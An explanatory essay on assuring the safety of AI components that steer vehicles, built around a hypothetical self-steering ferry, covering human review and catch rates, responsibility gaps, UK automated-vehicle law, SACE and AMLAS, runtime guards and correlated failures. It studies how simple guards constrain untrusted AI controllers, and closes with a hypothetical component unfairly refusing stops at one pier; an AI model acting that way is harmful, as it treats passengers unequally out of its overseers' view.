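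Letting people learn whether their decisions were right looks more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants got this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better joint results when people got feedback and worse results when they didn't. The evidence is tentative because few experiments deliberately varied feedback.

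The ferry company could use a simulator to let officers practise on the component's known failures and then measure how often they catch new ones. Catching 29 without a miss would support a claim that the catch rate is at least 90%, with 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The recommending component would take about three years to make 29 errors in service. The simulator's weakness is that an officer who meets an error every few minutes will be more suspicious than one who meets an error every five weeks.

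### Who answers for an error that nobody caught

Even a good officer will miss something eventually. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets this condition, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do after it has learned. The ferry's model doesn't learn in service, but nobody wrote its rules, so a weaker version of the argument still applies.

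Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Gaps*, distinguish three gaps:

- **The semantic gap** lies between what people want from a system and what its specification states. The ferry's might require it to keep clear of "vessels" without anyone having decided whether a swimmer counts.
- **The responsibility gap** arises when the people who would normally be morally responsible lacked enough control over the decision or knowledge of how the system would make it.
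- **The liability gap** arises when an injured person can't get compensation because the law finds nobody liable.

A company can appear to close the last two by naming a reviewer. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" in the same way, if the law holds them liable for accepting advice from a system whose design they can't influence.

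After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she was looking at her phone, but Elish's point still applies because she had no say in how Uber staffed its cars or when the cars alerted her.

Reviewers may accept this role willingly, but accepting responsibility does not give them more control. Most of the German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that responsibility stays with the physician. Three also acknowledged a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by a language model's output.

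Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that harm from a machine may be nobody's fault, as with some accidents. Otherwise, they say, the blame is indirect and falls on the people who designed, built or regulated a machine whose risk was too high. They think the real problem is too little control over the machine, which better engineering can fix.

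This seems right for much of what could go wrong on the ferry. The company chose how much time the officer has to veto and assumed a 60% catch rate without measuring it, so it should answer for the result even if it couldn't foresee the particular kayak. The argument is weaker in practice, because a supplier, a shipyard and a ferry company can each blame the others after an accident. It helps to decide, before the ferry sails, who will answer for one.

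Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in an authorised self-driving car who could take control but isn't driving is a "user-in-charge". Section 47 protects this person from criminal liability for the way the car drives itself. The law firm SHMA explains that the "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead. Cars that travel without a user-in-charge also need a licensed operator to oversee them.

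The protection has exceptions. For example, it ends if the car has signalled her to take over and the time allowed for the handover has run out. She also keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance.

Nobody can rely on this protection yet. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the law firm CMS doesn't expect it to be fully implemented, including the scheme for authorising cars, until the second half of 2027. The government's consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. These principles should make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the government has also asked for evidence on users' responsibility for offences.

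Some parts are further along. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Restrictions on marketing follow on 7 January 2027. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, the marketing restrictions appear to be meant to distinguish clearly between cars that can drive safely and legally without human monitoring and cars that only assist a driver.

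That line leaves out the people Elish worries about most. The Act protects a user because she doesn't have to watch the road, so someone whose job is to watch and intervene, like the Tempe operator, remains liable as a driver. A similar law for ships would protect an officer on the ferry that steers alone, but not one who has a few seconds to veto each turn.

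## What an assurance case must claim when the component decides

An officer who steers a ferry chooses its course, but she also slows down near a dinghy race even if it makes the ferry late, notices when the radar picture looks odd, accepts a rough turn to stay clear of a swimmer, and finds a safe place to stop when the engine overheats. The ferry's specification may mention none of this, because the people who wrote it could rely on a competent officer.

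If the company hands her decisions to a component, these unwritten jobs are the reason the builder has more to show:

1. A person who decides for a system also interprets its aim, notices unfamiliar conditions, weighs one harm against another and stops safely, often without anyone having specified these functions.
2. When a component decides instead, the person no longer supplies them.
3. The system still needs them, because its surroundings haven't changed.
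4. A component supplies a function reliably only if somebody designed or trained it to do so.
5. The builder therefore has to specify each function, decide what will perform it from now on, and show that the replacement works well enough.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) observe in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that traditional systems often rely on a human operator to handle unusual and unanticipated situations, which an autonomous system has to handle itself. A preprint, *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), compares the principles that engineers use to assure human organisations, software and AI-enabled systems. Some of the principles for human organisations mapped onto AI-enabled systems more directly than through software assurance. The mapping has been tested only lightly, in a workshop where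 experienced practitioners judged whether it looked plausible.

Written rules cover part of the officer's job. For example, the international collision regulations specify which vessel gives way. But Rule 2 also requires skippers to allow for special circumstances, and to depart from the other rules if necessary to avoid immediate danger, so whoever applies the rules must be able to recognise an exception.

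Some systems can do without a function once the person who performed it is gone. A table saw doesn't need to weigh harms, because stopping the blade is almost always right when a hand is near it. The builder can then drop that function from the list and explain why. Lift attendants, by contrast, lined up the car with the floor and kept passengers clear of the doors, and automatic lifts needed levelling gear, door sensors and interlocks to do the same.

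### Is the component simply more critical?

Safety engineers have a simpler explanation for the extra work. Many standards assign each function an integrity level based on the risk it carries and require more rigorous development and testing at higher levels. On this view, a component that decides gets a higher level because it carries more of the risk, and nothing else changes.

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, compare how three standards set the level. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the amount of risk reduction the function must deliver. DO-178B, for aircraft software, concentrates on how severe a failure would be. ISO 26262, for cars, also considers controllability, or how easily the driver or someone else could still avoid the harm.

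Controllability in ISO 26262 is similar to the ferry's catch rate. For the most severe hazards in the most common situations, the standard sets level B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C if at least 90% could, and D, the strictest, if fewer could. On this scale, the component that only recommends a course would be at level C, because the officer catches 90% of its errors. The component that turns unless she vetoes and the one that steers alone would both be at D.

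The level therefore rises as the officer's contribution shrinks, though it is the same for a catch rate of 60% as for none at all. Engineers used the same reasoning to require less of the computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, because they judged that a hard-wired second system would fail independently of the first and could provide part of the risk reduction.

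A landing accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows what the level leaves out. An Airbus A320's spoilers and reverse thrust slow it on the runway but could be catastrophic in the air, so its software allowed them only on the ground. In simplified terms, the software treated the aircraft as on the ground if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons. It also allowed the spoilers if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway, with weight on only one gear and its wheel aquaplaning. Neither condition was met, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

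The software had met its specification, and a higher integrity level would mostly have produced stronger evidence of that. The specification didn't require the software to recognise, as a pilot can, a landing that doesn't match the usual measurements.

A defender of integrity levels can fairly reply that the same standards require engineers to look for hazards first, and that a good search would have found the missing requirement. A search that starts by imagining the bridge without an officer should find the functions she supplied. But then engineers find the requirement through the search, and the level only affects how thoroughly they check the result. The claims in the case therefore come from the lost functions, and the level sets how strong the evidence for each claim has to be.

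### The 4+1 principles and their gaps

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly condense the software standards into four principles, plus a fifth numbered "4+1" because it applies to all the others. The fifth is that confidence in the software should match its contribution to risk, which is the idea behind integrity levels. If autonomy only made software more critical, meeting the first four principles would require no new methods.

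In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify gaps in assurance that keep autonomous AI-based systems from reaching integrity comparable to that of conventional systems. They look for the causes in the uncertainty of assurance arguments and propose extensions to conventional methods that may together reduce the gaps. On the self-steering ferry, an engineer would find such a gap at each of the five principles.

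**Requirements should address the software's contribution to hazards.** Some infusion pumps read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. Engineers can write a requirement against this because they can list the ways a key can fail. No such list could cover everything that might float into the ferry's path, and SACE accepts that nobody can specify every situation in an open environment such as a city street.

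**Requirements should keep their intent as they become more detailed.** The A320's designers lost the intent when they turned "on the ground" into "12 tons on each gear". If whoever chose the ferry's training images forgot rowing boats, the mistake may not appear in any sentence a reviewer could check.

**The software should satisfy its requirements.** NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software shut down the descent engines too early. The testers hadn't adequately checked its response to brief false touchdown signals, but they could have added that test. Compared with such a test, testing an image classifier on one picture of a kayak gives much weaker evidence about how it will handle the next picture.

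**Engineers should find and deal with hazardous behaviour that the design introduces.** In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its pilots false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart cleared the record of the fault, so when the backup failed, the software went back to the broken one. A careful reader of the design could have spotted this flaw, but nobody can find a model's hazardous behaviour by reading its weights. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what modern AI systems can do after training them.

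**Confidence in a component should match its contribution to risk.** The evidence for the 777's primary flight computers included mathematical proofs. A proof that the ferry's model recognises kayaks would need a formal definition of what a kayak looks like. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, is studying how far a learned component can satisfy DAL A, the strictest level for aircraft software. Its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses an approach called Overarching Properties. Even at this level, an applicant must first show that the defined behaviour is the behaviour people want, then that the implementation matches it and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm.

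### What counts as an acceptable decision

If the component only displays vessels, the builder can check its output against the vessels' actual positions. A decision needs a different standard. Suppose a kayak drifts ahead of the ferry while a tug is close on the starboard side. The ferry can pass very near the tug, brake hard enough to knock over standing passengers, or carry on and hope the kayaker moves. The officer would choose on the spot, but if the component steers alone, somebody has to decide in advance how it should choose.

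SACE requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but leaves the choice of definition to separate legal and ethical work. That choice is contentious. When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority.

Another proposal is to judge a vehicle in specific scenarios instead of by its average performance. This would help on the ferry, where a good average could hide a component that protects passengers at the expense of kayakers. The claim could then be that in each identified scenario, the ferry chooses a course that the agreed ranking of harms allows. Suitable evidence would be a record of who agreed the ranking, preferably including people who paddle in the harbour. It would also include a set of scripted dilemmas in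 which experienced captains judge the component's choices without knowing who made them.

### The operating domain and its edge

The component's builder needs a written list of the conditions the component can handle, though the officer needs no such list for herself. The hard part is choosing the level of detail. SACE gives the example of an office robot whose domain includes "doors". Some sensors, such as lidar, can't detect a glass door, so the description has to include materials. A harbour description that lists "small craft" could leave out the difference between a fibreglass dinghy, which carries some metal, and a paddleboard, which may hardly show on radar.

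The ferry also has to recognise when it is leaving the domain, often from indirect measurements. In one of SACE's examples, a car uses the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as the limit for rain. Measurements also take time. Say the ferry's trials cover visibility down to 500 metres, fog is cutting visibility by 100 metres a minute, and the sensor's readings are 90 seconds old. When the sensor reads 500 metres, actual visibility is already down to 350, so the builder needs to set the limit at a reading of 650.

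If visibility stays close to the limit, the ferry could switch in and out of automatic steering every few minutes. The builder can prevent this by requiring clearly better visibility for some time before the component takes over again. The claim is that the ferry recognises early enough when it is reaching any limit of its operating conditions, including when it is coming back within them. Trials in real fog can cover only some combinations of light, rain and traffic, so the builder would also need simulations.

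### Seeing correctly and deciding correctly

A ferry's AI component can detect a kayak and still steer badly. SACE separates "understanding", such as detecting an object, from "deciding", such as choosing to slow down or change course. For each decision, engineers tabulate what is actually there, what the system detects, and what it could do. If the ferry detects a kayak ahead but holds course, it will still hit it. If the detection is false, an emergency stop could cause a collision with a boat behind.

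The hazard description leaves out what the component believes, because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause. "The ferry is crossing, a kayak is ahead, and the ferry holds its course and speed" covers both a kayak the component missed and one it saw but misjudged. A builder who tests only detection will not find the misjudgment.

For the ferry that steers alone, the limit of one error in 10,000 encounters has to cover both wrong positions and wrong decisions. If the component gets the positions wrong once in 20,000 encounters, and this always leads to a wrong course, its decisions can go wrong only about once in 20,000 encounters when the positions are right. To measure this, the builder can feed the decision part the true positions in a simulator, so that any bad course results from a bad decision. A second round with realistic detection errors would show how well it handles them,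 for example by slowing down when a vessel vanishes from the data. A model that goes straight from camera images to steering commands would be harder to test this way, because it may have no separate list of positions to replace.

### Stopping without a person

In any of the first three arrangements, the officer can take the wheel when something fails. SACE warns against assuming that this will be quick, citing a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. The ferry covers 175 metres in that time. In another SACE example, a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels may pass control back and forth with its crew. The ship could keep control when the channel is already too narrow, or give it up when nobody is ready to take over.

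If the ferry steers alone, it needs what SACE calls a minimum risk strategy, a way to limit the danger without help. Satellites have one because they regularly lose contact with the ground. In "safe mode" they turn their solar panels to the sun and listen for commands. Stopping isn't necessarily safe for a ferry, because a tidal current of half a metre a second would carry it 150 metres in five minutes, perhaps into a shipping lane.

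After a partial failure, the ferry may be able to continue under tighter limits, which SACE calls a reduced operating domain. If it loses its long-range sensors and can detect obstacles only within 60 metres, and still needs 20 seconds to turn clear, it has to slow from 5 metres a second to less than 3. The claim is that from every point on the route, after any single failure, the ferry reaches an agreed safe state without a person's help. The builder can test this by cutting power, covering cameras and jamming the radio at different points on the crossing, and recording where the ferry ends up.

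### Authority, other people and later changes

An officer's licence, her employer and the law limit her authority, but a component can do whatever its connections allow, so the case must claim specific limits on the component. On the ferry, the component might control course and speed within the marked channel, but have no access to the passenger doors and no way to cancel an order from shore to stop. SACE describes an insulin pump that, if it loses its link to patients' records, must not change the dose until the link returns or a health professional acts. Inspectors can check the ferry's connections, and testers can send forbidden commands to confirm that they have no effect.

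The ferry also affects how other people steer. Rule 8 of the collision regulations requires course changes large enough for other vessels to notice, where circumstances allow, and advises against a series of small ones. A component might choose a dozen two-degree turns that would keep the ferry clear of a yacht, but the yacht's skipper, seeing no sign that the ferry is giving way, might turn into its path. Over a season, kayakers may learn that the ferry always gives way and start to cut in front of it, which would make the earlier trials less representative.

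*Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2026) calls behaviours emergent if nobody can explain them by examining the individual parts. The kayakers' behaviour fits this definition well, since no test of the component alone would predict it. Evidence would have to come from the harbour, for example from a comparison of how close other boats pass before and after the ferry starts steering itself.

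Finally, the claims have to remain true. An officer who notices a new pontoon steers around it, but the component may need new training data to do the same. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may update a model outside the owner's control, which undermines the assumption that an approved configuration stays fixed. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should last from the start of development until the system is retired, and cite an old complaint about cases that end up as "shelf-ware".

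The ferry company could claim that it runs only the approved version and reopens the case after any listed change, such as a new model, camera, route or speed. A contract with the supplier and an automatic version check would support the claim about the version. The company can use logs to find changes that nobody listed. For example, if the ferry usually detects kayaks at 160 metres in April and at 120 in September, the company should find out why before the distance falls to 100.

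The seven claims apply to the four arrangements as follows:

| Claim | Displays vessels | Recommends a course | Turns unless vetoed | Steers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable decisions | The officer judges | State the trade-offs behind the advice | State and justify the trade-offs | State and justify the trade-offs |
| Domain and its edge | Warn her outside the limits | Withhold advice outside the limits | Warn her in time to take over | Recognise the edge and act on it |
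| Decision quality | Not needed | Show it, allowing for her catch rate | Show it, allowing for a lower catch rate | Show it with no allowance |
| Fallback | Make a failed screen obvious | Make failed advice obvious | Hand over in time, or stop safely | Reach a safe state without a person |
| Limits on authority | No link to the steering | No link to the steering | Limit commands, and show that the veto works | Limit commands, and show that shore staff can stop it |
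| Effects on other people | Her lookout | Her lookout and judgement | Her attention, and other vessels | Passengers and other vessels |
| Validity after changes | Recheck detection | Recheck detection and advice | Recheck every claim, including her catch rate | Recheck every claim |

### How SACE and AMLAS build the case

The top claim in SACE's pattern is that the autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. The argument divides this claim into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it. The second part is needed because a system can leave that context while people still depend on it, for example when a ferry carrying passengers meets unexpected fog. Many safety cases would cover only the first part.

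SACE has eight stages. Engineers first define the operating context, including what the ferry does by itself. Next they identify hazardous scenarios by combining situations with decisions. They then write a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements for the whole ferry that deals with those scenarios. After that, they break these requirements down, justify the design, and look for failures it could introduce, repeating all three steps at each level of detail. The seventh stage covers operation outside the defined context, and the eighth verifies the system.

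At many points, the pattern requires a separate argument for confidence in the analysis itself. For example, a list of hazardous scenarios must come with reasons to think it is complete. The case must also examine transitions into and out of the domain with similar care. Under SACE, if the officer is steering through fog, the component should never take over again before the fog lifts.

SACE covers only the work done before a system enters service, so the ferry company has to add its own arrangements for monitoring and updates. It also does not cover groups of autonomous systems that work together. The company would need further analysis for a case such as two self-steering ferries that keep turning the same way to avoid each other.

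When a requirement reaches a component that uses machine learning, SACE hands it to a companion method. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. The process has six stages, which on the ferry would look like this:

1. **Scope:** engineers take the requirement to detect stationary kayaks from more than 100 metres, and describe the component's role on the ferry.
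2. **Requirements:** they translate it into measurable performance, and list the conditions, such as glare and spray, in which that performance has to hold.
3. **Data:** they show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with enough kayaks in low sun.
4. **Learning:** they justify the type of model and the way they trained it.
5. **Verification:** they test it on data that the developers didn't use.
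6. **Deployment:** they check that it still works on the ferry's own cameras and computers.

Each stage adds a piece to the component's argument, which then supports one claim in the case for the whole ferry.

### A sound component on an unsafe ferry

The University of York's AMLAS announcement, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), cautions that nobody can assure a system without justified confidence in its machine learning. But that confidence isn't enough to assure the system.

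The 100-metre figure depends on the ferry turning clear in 20 seconds. Suppose the supplier follows AMLAS, every claim in its case is true, and the component reliably detects kayaks at 110 metres. But the engineers timed the turn with an empty ferry. With 200 passengers on board, the turn takes 26 seconds, and the ferry covers 130 metres in that time. When the ferry is full, the component detects a kayak at 110 metres and immediately orders the correct turn, but the ferry still hits the kayak.

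The supplier had no way to find this mistake, because its case took the 100 metres as given. Raising the component's integrity level or adding another 100,000 pictures of kayaks would not correct it, because both address the one part that worked correctly. The engineers made the mistake in the case for the whole ferry, when they turned "keep clear of kayaks" into a distance. SACE requires them to justify that step and then to test the complete system. A single trial with sandbags on the seats would reveal the error.

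## Whether a guard can replace trust in the component

The full ferry hit the kayak because nothing on board checked whether the turn would clear it. A separate device that measured the distance to the kayak and reversed the propellers in time could have prevented the collision without anyone correcting the component. Engineers call such a device a guard. It is simpler than the component and blocks or replaces the component's unsafe outputs. If the guard works, the builder may not have to show much about the component.

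*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two approaches. The dependability perspective assumes little or nothing about the AI component and relies on guards to keep the system safe. The trustworthiness perspective claims some assurance for the component's behaviour, based on careful training, testing and internal checks. Many designs fall between the two, depending on how much the assurance case relies on the component.

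The boiler's relief valve shows the appeal of the dependability perspective. The valve limits the pressure however badly the boiler's controls behave, provided its assumptions hold. An engineer can trace a simple guard's rules, like the valve's spring, to its requirements. The supplier can also retrain the model without invalidating the evidence for the guard. Engineers have long used the same approach to include commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further and urge engineers to build systems that use AI safely instead of trying to align AI models.

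The case for the trustworthiness perspective is that a guard can enforce only limits that somebody has written down and that the guard can measure. Much of what the ferry's officer did was never written down. Simple guards also miss a lot. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which cars' automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Yet Waymo's taxis show one of their largest reductions in injury crashes at intersections. That reduction probably comes more from software that anticipates other cars than from last-second braking.

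### How Simplex hands over control

The best-known guard design is called Simplex. *S3A* (2012) describes its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. On the ferry it would work like this:

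1. The advanced controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command. This is the AI component.
2. The switching logic checks whether a simple, verified controller could still keep the ferry safe if the command took effect.
3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over and stops the ferry.
4. The advanced controller gets control back only when the ferry is well clear of danger.

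The second step depends on a distinction in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can also keep the system safe from then on. A ferry heading at full speed towards a kayak 30 metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the ferry can no longer stop in time. A guard therefore has to act while the state is still recoverable, before any limit is broken.

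For the ferry, the guard has to start braking when the measured distance to an obstacle ahead falls to:

(v + w) × t + v² ÷ 2a + w × v ÷ a + e

Here v is the ferry's speed, w is the speed of a kayak paddling towards it, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration, and e is the largest error in the measured distance. The first term is the distance the two boats close during the delay. The second is the ferry's braking distance, and the third is how far the kayak travels while the ferry brakes.

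Suppose the ferry and the kayak are moving towards each other, the ferry at 5 metres a second and the kayak at 1. The measurement may be a second old, the next check may be a second away, and the propellers need a second to reverse, so the delay is 3 seconds. Braking slows the ferry by 0.25 metres a second every second, and the sensor may overstate the distance by 5 metres. The guard must brake when the measured distance is 93 metres, which allows 18 metres for the delay, 50 for the ferry to stop, 20 for the kayak's movement while the ferry brakes, and 5 for the sensor error. If the engineers forgot the delay, they would set the limit at 75 metres, and in the worst case the ferry would still be moving at about 2.2 metres a second when it reached the kayak.

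The condition for giving control back to the component has to be stricter than the one for taking it away, as with the ferry's visibility limit. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced a pendulum with a neural network and a conventional backup. They calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region where they estimated the backup could still recover it. The backup took over at 1, and the network got control back only when the index fell to 0.1.

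### What the component still decides

Outside the 93 metres, the component can turn left, turn right, slow down or carry on, and its choice takes effect at once. It therefore keeps most of its latitude and directness. The guard makes this acceptable only if every choice in that region is tolerable, so the builder has to show that the region's boundary is in the right place, that the guard detects it in time, and that the backup works from there. The component must also have no other route to the steering, as the claim about limited authority requires.

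A guard can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Without a guard or an officer, the component would be allowed only one error in 10,000 encounters. If the guard stops 99% of errors from causing harm, the limit rises to one in 100. By the rule of three, the builder then needs about 300 encounters without an error to support the claim about the component, and about 300 component errors without a miss to support the claim about the guard. For 95% confidence in both claims together, the builder needs about 370 of each. Engineers can test the guard by sending it bad commands instead of waiting years for the component to make the errors.

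However, the boundary is easy to get wrong. If the engineers again ran their trials with an empty ferry, and 200 passengers reduce the deceleration to 0.2, the guard needs to brake at about 111 metres. The boundary also has to cover more than collisions ahead, because a guard that only measures the distance in front would let the component steer the ferry onto a sandbank.

A guard can also make the component's job harder. The full ferry needs 130 metres to turn clear of a kayak. If the guard treats the kayak as an obstacle until the turn is complete, the component has to start turning 223 metres away to avoid an emergency stop. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where the main system may have to give up a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brake. A guard that predicted the ferry's path could wait longer before braking, but would be more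 complex and harder to verify. Even the simpler guard means that a component that turns too late causes a sudden stop instead of a collision.

### A test on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, during five flights in September 2024. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits, which were a minimum and maximum altitude, the edge of a permitted airspace, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the forces on the pilot.

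An F-16 can't stop in the air, so the backup was a level 180-degree turn. The guard repeatedly calculated how close the aircraft would come to any limit if it began this turn immediately. It blended the pilot's commands with those of the backup rather than switching abruptly. The guard's share of control was 100% when that margin was zero and fell exponentially as the margin grew. If a certain margin gave the guard half the control, twice that margin gave it a quarter.

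The guard completed all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and permitted airspace, even when the pilot banked hard towards the edge. The aircraft exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the guard used a simplified model of how it responds to commands. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to.

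Even if the fourteen successful tests were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the guard fails less than about 19% of the time. Most of the confidence in the guard therefore has to come from its mathematical proof, which applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The small violations of the g limit show that the difference between the model and the real aircraft can matter. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of technology.

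The test is relevant to AI even though a pilot gave the commands, because the guard's calculation didn't depend on who gave them. But the ferry's guard has a harder task. It has to detect objects around the ferry, such as a kayak, while the aircraft could measure its own altitude, position and acceleration with ordinary instruments.

### Detecting a kayak without the component

A guard that relies on radar may miss a plastic kayak. If it uses a camera and a learned detector instead, it contains the same kind of model it is supposed to keep from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guards use no AI, either to perceive or to act. They say they are torn about self-driving cars, because guards without AI may intervene too crudely, and nobody yet knows how to assure guards that use AI to perceive the road.

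One reply is that the guard has an easier task than the component. It only needs to detect that something is there, not tell whether the object is a kayak or a log. Nesti and colleagues used this idea on a small rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. The rover had a camera, but its guard used only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. As an obstacle got closer, the guard limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle.

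Nesti and colleagues made the side safety zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 metre a second, so the guard depended on the component to some extent. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled that speed. The rover swerved more and the guard slowed it several times, but it still finished the course. This result is encouraging, but the paper illustrates each scenario with a sample run and gives no failure rate.

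The ferry company could also change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of letting it share the road. For the ferry, that might mean a channel closed to small boats, if the harbour authority agreed.

Where neither solution is practical, a learned guard may still be worth having. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tested one that relied on a camera alone, in 180 trials with a wheeled robot. The guard reduced collisions in most cases, but it slowed the robot in crowded areas, which occasionally made it run out of time. Results like these can show that a guard helps, but they can't support the claim that it catches 99% of errors in a harbour, so the builder would need evidence about the learned guard as well as the component.

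### When both fail together

If the component and the guard each miss one kayak in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same kayak once in 100 million encounters. At 10,000 encounters a year, that is once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that both miss kayaks only in heavy spray, which affects one encounter in 1,000, and that in spray each misses 10% of them. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall, since 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. But the chance that both miss the same kayak is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. That is a thousand times the figure from the first calculation, even though the two share no parts and fail independently in spray.

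| How the failures are related | Chance that both miss a kayak | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 years |
| Both happen only in spray | 1 in 100,000 | 10 years |
| Always happen together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 year |

In the last row, the guard adds nothing. A design comes close to this if the guard and the system it checks use the same camera and its lens is covered. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that the two can fail together if they share a corrupted camera stream or map. Separate sensors help, but the spray example shows that they aren't enough.

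Like Butler and Finelli, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, although they accept that diverse systems are usually more reliable than single ones. Their solution comes from nuclear power stations, which typically have three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The shutdown system has to meet the safety target on its own. The other two layers make shutdowns rarer, which is valuable because each shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

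On the ferry, a second learned system could steer around obstacles that the component missed, with the simple guard as the last resort. Suppose this reduces emergency stops from 50 a year to 10. If the builder has overestimated how independent the two learned systems are, there will be more emergency stops than expected, but the claim about collisions will still hold. The evidence for the simple guard has to cover the conditions in which the component is weakest, so the builder should test the guard in spray and low sun and replay the component's known failures, instead of relying on the guard's average catch rate.

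### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped ferry can drift into a shipping lane, so its backup may need to hold position against the current. That requires working engines, so the builder also needs to provide something for a power failure, such as an anchor. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a safety filter needs feasible corrective actions, up-to-date measurements, and a fallback for when its own calculation fails.

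A backup that is safe in some situations can be dangerous in others. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) reports a test with a robot racing car in which the ordinary controller crashed in all five runs and the backup controller in four out of five. With the verified guard, there were no crashes. The guard intervened 58% of the time on average, so the ordinary controller made far fewer of the effective decisions than its place in the design suggests. An assessor who wants to know how much agency a guarded component has should look at how often the guard intervenes.

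Sometimes every available action does some harm. *FAITH* (2026) describes a guard for a humanoid robot that looks for the action with the least predicted harm when it can't find a safe one. After a hard push, for example, the robot can fall away from a protected area instead of onto it. The guard is learned and has no formal guarantee, and the hardware demonstrations produced no statistics on harm. A guard like this on the ferry would need the same agreed ranking of harms as the component.

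Even a guard that prevents every collision can leave the ferry unable to finish its crossing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most guards check for immediate dangers, such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. The ferry could give way to one yacht after another until the tide was too low to reach the pier. The company could prevent this by setting a minimum for the remaining time and water depth, and adding a backup that turns the ferry round while it can still get home.

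### Harms with no distance to measure

Suppose the ferry stops at small piers on request, and the company lets the component refuse a stop if the approach looks risky. After a year, it has refused stops at one pier twice as often as at the others. A guard can check whether the ferry is 93 metres from a kayak, but no instrument measures whether a refusal is unfair. Each refusal may look reasonable, and a cautious guard would also refuse.

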